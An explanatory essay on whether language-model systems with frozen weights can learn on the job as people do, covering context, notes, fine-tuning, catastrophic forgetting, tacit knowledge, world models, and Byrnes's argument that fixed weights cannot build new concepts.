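# Whether language-model systems can learn as generally as people do, and the argument that reliance on language limits them

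## How a language-model system learns, and what is in dispute

Large language models are programs that produce text, code and other output a piece at a time, after training on very large collections of human writing. Developers add software that lets the models take actions and work through long jobs, and companies give the resulting systems work that people used to do. Researchers disagree about whether such a system can learn a job, or any new skill, as generally as a person can. Much of the disagreement concerns the usual design choice to keep a model fixed while it is in everyday use. The system then has to store what it learns from experience as text, which may leave out much of what a person gains from practice.

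Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcast host, proposed testing whether an AI video editor would, after six months, understand the employer's preferences, the channel and the audience as well as a human editor would. A person who starts this job in January gets some cuts wrong, watches the producer's reactions, sees which clips the audience shares, and by June makes most choices without deliberating. A few of the lessons are in a notebook, but most are in the person's brain, which practice has physically altered. A language-model agent that starts on the same day also gets cuts wrong and receives corrections, but its model's parameters are the same in June as in January, unless the developer has swapped in a newer model, which ordinarily learned nothing from this particular job. The change is in a folder of files, which holds a style guide, a list of rejected cuts and some worked procedures. Each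 morning the model starts from its original state and reads part of the folder.

### Training, and why it stops

A language model is a large network of simple units. Every connection between two units has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one influences the other. The weights start out random, and training consists of adjusting them. The model reads and writes tokens, usually pieces of words, though a token can also stand for a piece of code, image or sound. During pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure looks up the token that does come next and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Written out, it lowers the quantity

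−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the text and θ (theta) stands for all the weights together.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells its customers that a model fresh from pretraining is not especially good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further and changing its weights. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning usually begins with examples of good answers and then moves on to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, people or automatic checks score the attempts, and the training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable.

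The developer then releases the model and, in nearly all cases, freezes it, so a user's praise for an answer does not change the weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, a magazine article in Transformer, points out that freezing protects the model, because if it updated on every reaction, malicious users could teach it racism and well-meaning ones would gradually train away its original abilities. The article also quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who adds that safety tests from before release may no longer hold for a model that keeps changing. Freezing is a convention, and there are exceptions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on real user sessions and produces a new version about every five hours.

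A frozen model's output still depends on its context, the tokens it can take into account at one moment. Anthropic's *Glossary* likens the context to working memory. Its length is limited; by early 2026 several developers offered one to two million tokens, and Transformer puts the upper figure at about 25 novels. If the context contains a few worked examples, the model does better at the next case of the same kind, with no change to any weight. OpenAI demonstrated this in-context learning with GPT-3 in 2020. Patel gives the example of co-writing an essay with a model. Its suggestions are bad for several paragraphs, until he rewrites a paragraph from scratch and shows it the result. The next suggestions are good, but the improvement is lost when the session ends.

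The software around the model, called the harness, selects what goes into the context, carries out the actions the model requests, and stores any information that should be kept after the session ends.

### Four ways to carry experience forward

The harness can keep the full record of the job in the model's context, so the model has each correction in its original wording as soon as it arrives. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a review of agent memory, describes this method as almost immediate in effect and fairly high in fidelity over short stretches. The method breaks down over long ones. A record of six months of video editing will not fit in the context, and even when a record fits, accuracy can drop sharply depending on its length, the position of the needed passage and the complexity of the task.

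Compaction shortens the record so that work can continue after the context is full. In Anthropic's version, the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns of the conversation, and a developer can choose to keep the latest turns word for word. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* directs developers to write their own summarizing instructions when the default summary drops something a later turn needs, so the company expects some loss. Patel experienced this loss with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which would often undo an optimization the two had worked out together because the summary had omitted the reason for it. Anthropic also offers a milder technique that clears only bulky results the agent could fetch again and keeps a record that it fetched them.

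Notes are text that a system writes for itself and reads again later. Anthropic's memory tool, for example, lets the model create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists from one conversation to the next. Notes may record particular episodes, general facts, or procedures, such as a written skill for trimming interviews. A person can read, correct or delete a note, and the store can grow without any change to the model. But a note has no effect until the harness retrieves it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the term "functional forgetting" for a memory that still exists but has fallen so low in the search ranking that the model never receives it. Stale and contradictory entries also accumulate, and retrieving a wrong one can do harm.

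The remaining way is to change the model's weights by fine-tuning it on what happened in the job. The model can then apply the lesson without retrieving it or using up context, and may extend it to cases unlike the one that taught it. To limit the changes, developers can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Google's Titans design keeps the main model frozen during use while a small memory module updates its own weights. Unlike a mistaken note, a mistaken lesson in the weights cannot be deleted individually. Training may also turn a passing remark or the model's own error into lasting behaviour, and can damage what the model learned earlier.

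### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers have known since 1989 that training a neural network on one task after another can overwrite what it learned first. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), by a group that signs itself the CLE Team, defines catastrophic forgetting as a substantial loss of earlier capabilities caused by later learning. It happens because the same weights store many facts and serve many abilities, while training on new material measures only the error on that material. After learning tasks 1 to k, a network should keep the sum of its losses on all of them, L₁ + … + Lₖ, low. But the data for the earlier tasks are mostly gone, so each training step is calculated to lower only Lₖ, even if the change to the shared weights ruins performance on task 1.

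Transformer calls the loss sudden and complete, and says that developers must retrain a model on everything it already knew in order to add something new. The research that Hou and colleagues survey suggests the loss is less severe. Successive rounds of fine-tuning did erode domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension in models of one to seven billion weights, and the larger models in that range lost more. Other experiments found damage to instruction-following and safety behaviour as well. But part of the measured loss was recoverable, because the model still had the knowledge and had only stopped applying it correctly to the task. Freezing the bottom layers of the network largely prevented this problem. In another study, mixing a little of the original text into the new text and carefully scheduling the size of the training steps let models of 405 million and 10 billion weights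 learn new material with almost no decline on the old.

Reinforcement learning also tends to cause less forgetting than fine-tuning a model on examples it didn't produce, apparently because training on its own output changes its behaviour less. All of these remedies rely on engineers to choose the data and watch the results, so none of them amounts to an agent that retrains itself after each day's work.

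### What an update changes

One formula covers all four methods. *Continual Learning Exam* describes a learner at stage n by two things, its weights θₙ and its stored state sₙ, where the stored state is everything the learner retains outside the weights, such as memories and skills. Experience eₙ, meaning a record of actions and their results with any feedback, goes into an update rule Uₙ, and out come new weights and a new state:

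(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

For a system with fixed weights the rule reduces to

Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

The weights do not change after release, so θₙ equals θ₀ for every n. On day 180, the agent's handling of a new assignment therefore depends on θ₀, the assignment, and whatever part of the stored state the harness supplies. Any change in how the agent works after six months must come from the stored state. Over the same period, the human editor has updated both the notebook, which corresponds to the stored state, and the brain, which corresponds to the weights.

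Even when the language model's weights are fixed, the system's stored state can include more than text, such as a small trained component that selects which past cases to retrieve. It can also include instructions for taking better notes, in which case the update rule improves with experience.

The formula also helps with a dispute over the word "learning". Transformer takes learning to be, at its core, a change in the weights, and by that definition the agent has learned nothing in six months. *Continual Learning Exam* defines continual learning more broadly, as an agent's use of experience to update its weights, its stored state or both, to improve later work and keep useful earlier abilities. The broader definition seems preferable, if only because it leaves open how good the agent can get.

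### Two sides and three claims

One side holds that language-model systems cannot match what people gain from immersion and practice. Patel thinks that people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they work. On this view, written instructions are a poor substitute, much as no child learns the saxophone from notes on other students' mistakes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that the gap is major, according to Transformer. Some on this side blame the frozen weights, and expect that no amount of text in the context will give a model a real grasp of ideas missing from its training. They consider a system human-level only if it can acquire new skills about as well and as efficiently as people.

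The other side argues from what the systems can do. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, without a separate breakthrough. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that an agent can keep improving through its memory while the underlying model stays intact. Many on this side apply a performance standard, by which a system is human-level if it does the tasks people do, however it came to do them. A model that already knows most of a job when it is deployed also has less to learn afterward.

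The case against learning through text contains three claims, and evidence for one of them often turns up in support of another.

One claim is that words can't capture everything people learn from experience. Some of what the human editor knows by June, such as a feel for when a pause has gone on too long, may be impossible to describe. If so, even an unlimited and perfectly organized archive of writing would lack it. The claim doesn't necessarily apply to everything a context can hold, since tokens can also encode sound and images.

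The claim that notes lose things is about storage. The lesson was put into words at some point, but it was lost in the summary or missed in the search. Patel's lost optimization is an example, although he uses it to argue that a text summary cannot hold rich tacit experience (knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words). The reason for a code change can be written in ordinary engineering prose, and a better summary would have kept it.

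The claim that fixed weights cannot build new understanding concerns what a model can do with the text it has. Even if an experience is put into words without loss and every word is in the context, the model may fail to use it if it rests on concepts that training never supplied. Better notes would not help with that. The problem would not arise in a job that involves only familiar concepts, as video editing probably does.

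If the agent is still a mediocre editor in June, that alone does not favour any of the three explanations. If giving it the complete record instead of the notes fixes the problem, the notes were leaving out something it needed. If reading the full record does not help but fine-tuning on it does, the record contained enough information, and the problem was how a frozen model uses it. If only practice on real footage with real reactions helps, words probably did leave something out. The agent might also be weak for reasons unrelated to learning. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's essay, guessed that this was the more common case across useful tasks, and that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would handle the podcast work.

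The performance standard is a different kind of reply because it concerns what the term "human-level" should require, not the facts about learning. Someone can grant that words omit things, that notes lose things and that frozen weights build no new understanding, and still call a system human-level because it does the work. No experiment on notes or weights could refute that position. The facts about learning become relevant again when the task is six months in a job, since doing that task well includes learning the job.

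## The argument that words leave out what practice teaches

In June 2025, Patel published a comparison with saxophone lessons to argue that words leave something out. A child learns the instrument by blowing into it, listening to the sound and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead gives each student only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When that student fails too, the teacher improves the instructions for the next one. Patel thinks no child would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became, and that users have no other way to teach a language model.

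The argument has five steps:

1. Written instructions cannot supply everything a player gains by playing.
2. Every student is new, so nothing an earlier student gained by playing reaches the next one except through the instructions.
3. Therefore no student in the series will play well, however long it continues.
4. A deployed language model is in the students' position, since every session starts from the same weights and only text passes between sessions.
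5. Therefore a deployed model will not acquire skills of this kind through use.

The conclusion needs both step 1, the premise about words, and step 2, the premise about a fresh learner each time. Gaps in the instructions would hardly matter if the same student came back every day, because practice would fill them. Having a new student every day would also be no handicap if the instructions could supply everything.

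The comparison is weakest at step 4. Patel's students stop at the first mistake, whereas a model can attempt a task many times in one session and see each result. The students are also beginners, while a model starts every session with all the skill its training gave it. For many jobs, a closer comparison is a professional clarinettist who picks up a saxophone and has a predecessor's notes to work from. The predecessor was an exact copy of the clarinettist, prone to the same mistakes, so the warnings in those notes are more useful than one student's would be to another. With these changes, the argument is much weaker for work close to what the model already does well, but most of it still applies to skills that are new to the model. Patel also limits the premise about words, since he expects text summaries to be brittle mainly outside software engineering, which he calls very text-based.

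### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers debated the first premise long before language models existed. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) attacked the doctrine that acting intelligently means first considering the right propositions and then carrying them out. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about applying maxims would not help, because he would have to know how to apply that one too. Ryle argued that the doctrine therefore leads to a regress. People can consider a rule well or badly, so if doing anything well required first considering a rule well, that would require considering another rule well, and nobody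 could ever begin.

Ryle's weak player has excellent notes, so the example shows a limit of the reader more than a limit of words. Ryle held that it is "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he described novices who memorize a logical formula and only later learn to recognize the pattern in real arguments. So the same page of an agent's notes can be useless to one model and valuable to another. A trained network may well be a competent reader in Ryle's sense, since it applies many rules that nobody wrote into it.

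Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, came closer to saying that words leave something out. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), and his example was that people recognize a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he worked out the rule that a cyclist follows to stay upright. The rider steers toward the side on which the bicycle is falling, along a curve that tightens with the lean and loosens with speed:

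curvature ∝ angle of lean / speed²

Hardly any cyclist knows Polanyi's rule for balancing a bicycle, and learning it would not help anyone ride, partly because it omits other factors that matter in practice. If Polanyi is right, an agent's notes can be incomplete before any summarizing starts, because whoever writes them can record only what they can state. But cyclists face two separate difficulties. They cannot state the rule, and they could not calculate with it fast enough even if they knew it. A computer steering a bicycle would not have the second difficulty, and Polanyi largely removed the first by writing the rule down. Someone else may therefore be able to write down knowledge that the person who has it cannot state.

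Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's division in "Knowing How" (2001). On their account, knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing, of a particular way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride. In the summary that Alva Noë quotes in *Against Intellectualism* (2005), they read Ryle's regress as assuming that every use of knowledge needs a separate act of contemplation. They denied this assumption. On their view, for example, someone who turns a doorknob uses the knowledge that turning it opens the door, without having to think about it. Noë suggested that a regress argument close to Ryle's succeeds.

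Stanley and Williamson argue that knowing how is knowing a fact, but they add that the person must grasp the fact in a practical way. Their account therefore doesn't support the conclusion that a file of facts could contain know-how. A beginner who watches a cyclist and hears "that is a way for you to ride" has learned a true proposition and still can't ride. Critics find this practical way of grasping a fact obscure. Still, the account implies, much like Ryle's, that a sentence in a file produces skilled action only in a reader that can already turn it into action.

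### Language as one format among several

In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argue that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. Browning is a philosopher, and LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, is one of the founders of modern neural networks. They observe that every format compresses information and that formats differ in what they drop. Language is good at conveying objects, their properties and the relations between them, but poor at conveying irregular shapes, brushwork, the workings of a complicated mechanism, or the movements that keep a surfer on a wave. A musical score, a recording of the piece and the ability to play it are three different things. Pictures have gaps too, since no picture expresses "either Picasso or Twombly".

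The point about formats is sound, and it applies to notes. A sentence such as "the pause before the answer was too long" leaves out most of what a video editor saw and heard. The conclusion is less secure, because part of its support came from the failures of 2022 models, which could explain long division but not do it and could keep track of only about a paragraph. Contexts have since grown to a million tokens or more, so the inability to track more than a paragraph was not a limit of language. Browning and LeCun also count the patterns in a trained neural network as a separate format, one suited to know-how. A language model's weights are in that format even if all its training data were text. Words limit what such a model can take in during training and, after release, also limit what the system can store. How much a learner can recover from words alone is partly an empirical question,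 which researchers have studied in blind people and in text-only models.

One reply to this argument is that tokens need not be words. Developers now train models on images and sound as well as text, and an agent can file the rejected clip itself instead of a description of it. LeCun rejects this reply in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation between him and Manyika, saying that cutting video into pieces and treating them like words does not work very well. A model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do that for every possible next video frame. Even a small frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values of 256 levels each, has 256^196,608 possible forms, a number with more than 470,000 digits.

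That number cannot be the whole objection, since there are also countless possible pages of text, and models handle these by predicting one small piece at a time. LeCun's stronger point is that much of the detail in a frame, such as how each leaf on a tree will move next, cannot be predicted from what the model has seen. A model that has to predict all of it wastes resources on noise.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder E turns each observation x into a more abstract description, and a predictor P estimates the next description from the current one. In versions built for acting, the predictor also receives the action a. Training reduces the distance

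‖P(E(xₜ), aₜ) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖

so the encoder can drop details that are impossible to predict. An encoder that gave the same description to everything would reduce the distance to zero and be useless, and preventing this collapse is the main difficulty. To act, the system searches for actions whose predicted result is close to the description of a goal image.

According to *RoboJEPA* (2026), researchers trained one such system, V-JEPA 2-AC, on over a million hours of internet video and then on a small amount of robot recordings. It could then handle objects with a robot arm without training on the particular task. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that the system takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable system that generates pixels takes about 4 minutes. Sixteen seconds is a large improvement but still slow for a single movement.

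LeCun left Meta and has committed his career to this approach. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he raised about $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds such world models, meaning systems that predict how the physical world will respond. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that large language models are not the future of AI. In Paris that July, he argued that a young child learns more about the world just by watching it than the largest chatbot can learn from all online text.

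### Robots built on language models

Other robot builders kept the language model. To make a vision-language-action model, engineers take a network trained on text and images and train it further on recordings of robots at work, so that it outputs movement commands. The company Physical Intelligence released one such model, π0.5, in 2025. Its training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes, along with recordings from other robots and material from the web. A robot running π0.5 could then tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data.

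A system that began with text can therefore acquire skills that nobody could put into a manual, provided its later training includes movement. This is good evidence that building on a language model doesn't rule such skills out. But it doesn't answer the premise about a fresh learner, because π0.5 acquired its skills in training. In its ordinary form, its weights stay fixed during use, as a chatbot's do. If it breaks a plate in a customer's kitchen, only something in the stored state could make it more careful the next day.

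Patel draws a different lesson from robots. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he calls robotics fundamentally an algorithms problem, because people need very little training to operate today's robots remotely and do useful work with them. Developers, by contrast, have to go into a thousand homes to teach a model to pick up dishes or fold laundry. The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, since the remote operator has been handling dishes since childhood. But π0.5 also had earlier training, and it is hard to believe that a person would need 400 hours of recordings to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen with robot arms.

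The remote operator also complicates the view that intelligence needs a body. Benjamin Spiegel defends a careful version of that view in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025). He argues that a general intelligence has to solve physical problems, such as repairing a car or untying a knot, that do not reduce to manipulating symbols. He contrasts these with the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from inside a network that had seen only lists of moves, which some people took as a sign that language models form a picture of the world. But unlike sweeping a floor, Othello can be played entirely with pen and paper. The network had also picked up shortcuts that do not hold in every game, such as treating one square as empty if its name had not appeared before another's.

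Spiegel does not think adding images and actions solves the problem. Developers often train a separate part for each kind of data and then join the parts, although one picture can have many correct captions and people can carry out one instruction with many different movements. The joined system may then lack a single concept that connects the word, the picture and the movement. He proposes instead that learning should start from interacting with an environment, with one system for all perception and one for all action.

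The argument depends largely on how it defines general intelligence. If the definition includes tying knots and repairing cars, a system that cannot do them fails by definition, but much paid work involves neither. Programmers, translators and tax advisers already work mostly with text, though the skill their work requires may still be hard to write down. In 2025 Patel gave models chores of this kind, such as cleaning up transcripts and picking passages to post, and rated the results five out of ten. By his account, the models lacked the ability to improve over time, and a body would not obviously have given them that ability.

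### Practice as a source of data

Part of Spiegel's case survives without the body, namely that a learner has to act and see what happens. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, treat observation and action as the two basic ways to learn, and take walking as an example of the second. Toddlers do not begin by imitating how adults walk. They roll, crawl and wobble until they have a gait that works. In mathematical terms, a learner of this kind looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes

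J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the action taken, and r is the reward. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over everything that might happen under that policy. Unlike an observer, which receives the same data whatever it does, a learner that acts receives data that depend on its policy, including the results of its own mistakes. A saxophone student gets this kind of data by playing, but not by reading instructions.

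Reinforcement learning fits the formula exactly, and developers use it on language models, so the models do practise before release. Patel grants this but denies that it resembles the deliberate, adaptive way people learn. His human editors got very good by noticing many small things, and nobody had to build a practice environment for each part of their work. In his reply to the essay, Greenblatt argues that the difference is one of degree. He thinks people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and then adjust, much as reinforcement learning does, but that AI systems judge their own success less reliably and learn less from each attempt. Dupoux and colleagues also say that learning from action is notorious for needing many attempts. Greenblatt's account is more useful than Patel's because researchers can measure both shortfalls and see whether they shrink.

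### A macrophage on a slide

Patel's December 2025 essay gives the example of a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a large immune cell that engulfs microbes and dead cells) or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it.

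Suppose the biologist hands the job to an agent with fixed weights. She can put some of what she knows into notes: which stain the lab uses, how large a macrophage should appear at this magnification, which old batch of stain leaves dark specks, and when to ask for a second opinion.

The cell's appearance is harder to put into words. She might write that the body of the cell seems foamy, but that means little to a reader who has never seen one on this lab's slides. She can instead put forty small labeled images into the context as image tokens, half of them showing macrophages and half showing look-alikes.

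Even well-chosen examples will miss cases she did not think of, so the agent also needs feedback on its own attempts. It sorts a new batch, she corrects it, and the lab applies a second stain that marks macrophages to check the doubtful dots. The corrections focus on what this agent confuses, which she could not have known in advance. Each corrected image can be added to the file, so the results of practice carry over to the next session even though the agent's weights do not change.

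For this task, sentences do leave out some of what practice teaches, but that matters little because the file can also hold pictures. Playing the saxophone is a harder case. A recording captures the sound but not the player's lip pressure or breath, so a useful file would also need sensor readings of both, and a player able to act on them.

Patel objects to the cost of training a network to recognize macrophages, not to the idea that one could learn to do it. A custom training pipeline for the way one lab prepares its slides would not pay for itself, and the same worker has a hundred other small tasks that call for judgment and differ from day to day. He argues that people are valuable because they can learn each of these from a spoken correction or their own experience, and then generalize. If forty labelled images in the context are enough, the agent can do something similar without a custom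 pipeline. Otherwise, somebody has to retrain the model for this lab, which brings back the cost Patel objects to.

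## The argument that a model with fixed weights cannot build new understanding

Forty labelled images might be enough to teach the biologist's agent, because its model has already learned what a cell is and what a stain does. The agent would be using ideas the model already has to learn something new. In 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a language model's learning after release always works this way. He thinks a model with fixed weights can take in new facts but cannot build new ideas, however much text its harness stores for it.

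### Information and knowledge

Byrnes distinguishes information, which keeps a system up to date on what is happening, from knowledge, meaning ways of thinking about the world and acting in it. He thinks most discussion of continual learning is about lost information, which is why people propose longer contexts and better retrieval. His main examples of learning are the human brain and AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. Both have a procedure for choosing the next action and a rule for permanently updating their adjustable parameters. AlphaZero started from random weights, with no expert games to copy, and built each improvement on earlier ones.

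Byrnes doubts that even the best imaginable system of notebooks could replace the 20 years of work that would turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert. He also doesn't think any text in the context window could make GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, perform like GPT-5. These examples are persuasive about beginners, but they show less about what a current model could achieve with notes, because it starts a job with much more knowledge than a 15-year-old has.

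His next example removes that advantage. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has described future AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre. Byrnes imagines sealing the data centre for 100 years with a virtual world inside. Human geniuses living there, he argues, would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Language models with fixed weights would have to learn each new field from the text that earlier sessions had written about it. Byrnes is confident that a model with only a textbook in its context could not understand, criticize and extend a science unlike anything in its training. He would expect a much smaller difference between people and models over one minute, because people hardly form new concepts that fast either.

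Byrnes also describes an experiment in which developers would train a model on text with linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, removed. They would then put several linear algebra textbooks in the context and ask hard questions that the books do not answer. Nobody has run this experiment. As indirect evidence, Byrnes cites the billions that companies spend on training data, researchers' reports that models fall back on familiar concepts when the work is very new, and the trouble models have with unusual private codebases. This evidence fits his view, but it fits others too, because training data also improves performance on familiar work and newly hired programmers find strange codebases hard. He also cited mathematicians' impression that models had not produced useful new concepts, which needs to be reassessed after the AI proofs of autumn 2026.

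### Imitating a learner

The technical part of the argument concerns a deep Q network, a type of program that DeepMind trained to play Atari games in 2013. In Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

(r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

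where r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ discounts later rewards. The network's estimate for one moment thus moves toward the reward it got plus its own estimate for the next moment. Play is random at the start and becomes skilled over a million or more updates.

Suppose that a transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, learns to predict every move in a recording of this process. Its developers then freeze its weights and have it play the moves it predicts. Byrnes does not expect it to keep improving for another ten million moves and find strategies that appear nowhere in the recording, as the deep Q network might. The deep Q network improves because its weights change. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight updates using only its activations, the temporary values it computes as it processes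 its context.

An ideal imitator could reproduce the deep Q learner from the recording. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method, considers every possible program, favours short ones, and drops those that contradict the data. The deep Q algorithm is one of those programs, so with enough of the recording the method would settle on it and then run it. But the method needs unlimited computing power. Training a transformer searches only the functions that a pass through the network can compute for some choice of weights, which is a much narrower set. More data brings the transformer closer to the best match in that set, but even the best match may imitate the learner poorly.

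Byrnes applies the same argument to imitating a person. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But he does not think it can imitate Joe's learning in a way that would extend to years of work on a field nobody has written about. He concludes that the only practical way to find out where a large learning algorithm ends up after millions of steps is to run the steps and change the weights.

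Byrnes meant this as a narrow point and did not conclude that language models are stupid or that they cannot lead to superintelligence. He left open whether a system that retrains itself would work, and whether imitation is the main source of the abilities of today's leading models, which have also had reinforcement learning. In later exchanges he went further, saying that reinforcement learning cannot teach a fixed model to learn in this way either. This stronger claim is the one that matters for deployed systems, because they have had such training. It depends less on imitation than on what a transformer can do with its context.

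### Layers and written reasoning

A transformer produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through its layers. A layer can use what the layer below it computed for the current token and for earlier ones, but not results from higher layers. If one idea depends on another, the model therefore has to work them out in order as it moves up the layers. For example, understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Byrnes argues that a model that had not learned linear algebra in training would run out of layers before it reached the idea it needed.

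Written reasoning gets around the limit on the number of steps, because each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can run up to a million layers in sequence. Byrnes replies that this doesn't help, because the reasoning written so far is like more pages of a textbook, and the same weights have to make sense of it in every pass. A student's notes are useful to her because her brain has changed since she began the course. If she could send them back to herself before it started, she would still have to spend weeks learning the subject.

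Some text seems easier for a model to read than other text, which the reply doesn't account for. A model might reason for a thousand tokens to reach the sentence "a matrix is a rule that turns one arrow into another", and its early layers might then process that sentence without repeating the reasoning. Byrnes would say that good textbooks already contain such sentences. But those were written for people, and reinforcement learning could reward a model for finding explanations that suit its own early layers, and for trying another when one fails.

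The disagreement is therefore about whether, for every concept that matters, some text would let the model make progress within a single pass. If no such text exists for eigenvectors, longer reasoning will not help a given model understand them. Text is a narrow channel between passes. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while each layer passes thousands of numbers to the next. The model also stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, but its early layers can read only those computed by early layers.

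### Learning rules inside a fixed network

Fixed weights can nevertheless carry out a real learning rule. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied models whose context held N pairs of inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, all produced by the same unknown linear rule y = Wx. A standard way to learn W is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes W a little in the direction that most reduces the squared error. Starting from W = 0, one step of size η gives

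W = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ

and the prediction for a new input x is then

(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The formula adds up the known outputs, each weighted by how closely its input matches the new one. Attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens, computes the same kind of weighted sum. One layer with a slightly simplified form of attention can therefore perform exactly one step of gradient descent, and K layers can perform K steps.

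Von Oswald and colleagues then trained small models on random problems of this kind. A single layer learned weights almost identical to those in the construction. It also matched gradient descent on inputs outside the training range, where both did worse. Models with several layers did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent and matched an improved version of it. The match was weaker with the standard form of attention.

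The result refutes the idea that nothing can learn unless its weights change. Byrnes accepts the result but cites it as evidence that the effect is small, since 100 layers give about 100 steps per pass, while the deep Q network makes a million or more updates. That comparison is rough because the trained models improved on plain gradient descent and used all the examples in each step, so they may need fewer steps. But the models were small and solved linear problems, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only part of in-context learning in large models.

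Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tried almost exactly what Byrnes considers impossible. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning on many separate tasks and saved each complete history of observations, actions and rewards. Then they trained a transformer to predict every action from the history before it, minimizing

−Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ; θ)

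where hₜ₋₁ is the history so far and oₜ is the current observation. The histories spanned many attempts and the original learner kept improving, so an accurate prediction often had to be a slightly better action than those already in the context. After training they fixed the weights and gave the model new tasks.

One of these tasks was Dark Room, a nine-by-nine grid with an invisible goal. The agent is given its own position and 20 moves per attempt, and only a reward indicates where the goal is. Another task had an invisible key and door, with 6,561 possible combinations of positions. Laskin and colleagues report that the model improved from one attempt to the next with no change to its weights, and needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated.

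Byrnes doubts that the model learned how to learn. The tasks in each family are simple and very similar. In Dark Room, a model could improve by following a fixed search route and returning to wherever it last found a reward. Faster learning can also be misleading evidence. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game may then win in two because they have learned how to beat that opponent, without getting any better at learning games. Byrnes proposes ending the recordings well before the original learner reaches its best play, then checking whether the model trained on them goes on to outperform everything in them. He found no such result in the three papers of this kind that he had read.

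One of Laskin and colleagues' experiments is harder to dismiss. In training, the model chose among ten slot machines, and the odd-numbered ones were the likely winners 95 percent of the time. In the test the reverse was true, with the even-numbered machines favored, and the model still learned which machines to prefer. It could not have done this by relying on a memorized preference for odd numbers. But keeping a tally for ten machines is a very small skill, and a model that can do it may still be unable to build a new field of mathematics.

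### Guessing among known hypotheses

Another account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, a view that Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma proposed in 2022. Training gives the model a large set of hypotheses h about what sort of text it might be reading, each with a prior probability. The context then shifts the probabilities:

P(h | context) ∝ P(context | h) × P(h)

Suppose a model assigns a 1 percent probability to the hypothesis that a video producer likes abrupt cuts, and then receives three corrections that are each five times as likely if the hypothesis is true. The odds rise from 1:99 to 125:99, or a probability of about 56 percent, so the model has learned something about the producer without any change to its weights. But a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero even after ten million tokens, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. Byrnes thinks that a truly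 new science is in this position, far outside anything the model can consider. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on weight-based memory, makes the milder claim that in-context learning probably recombines representations the model already has, while changes to the weights could form new ones.

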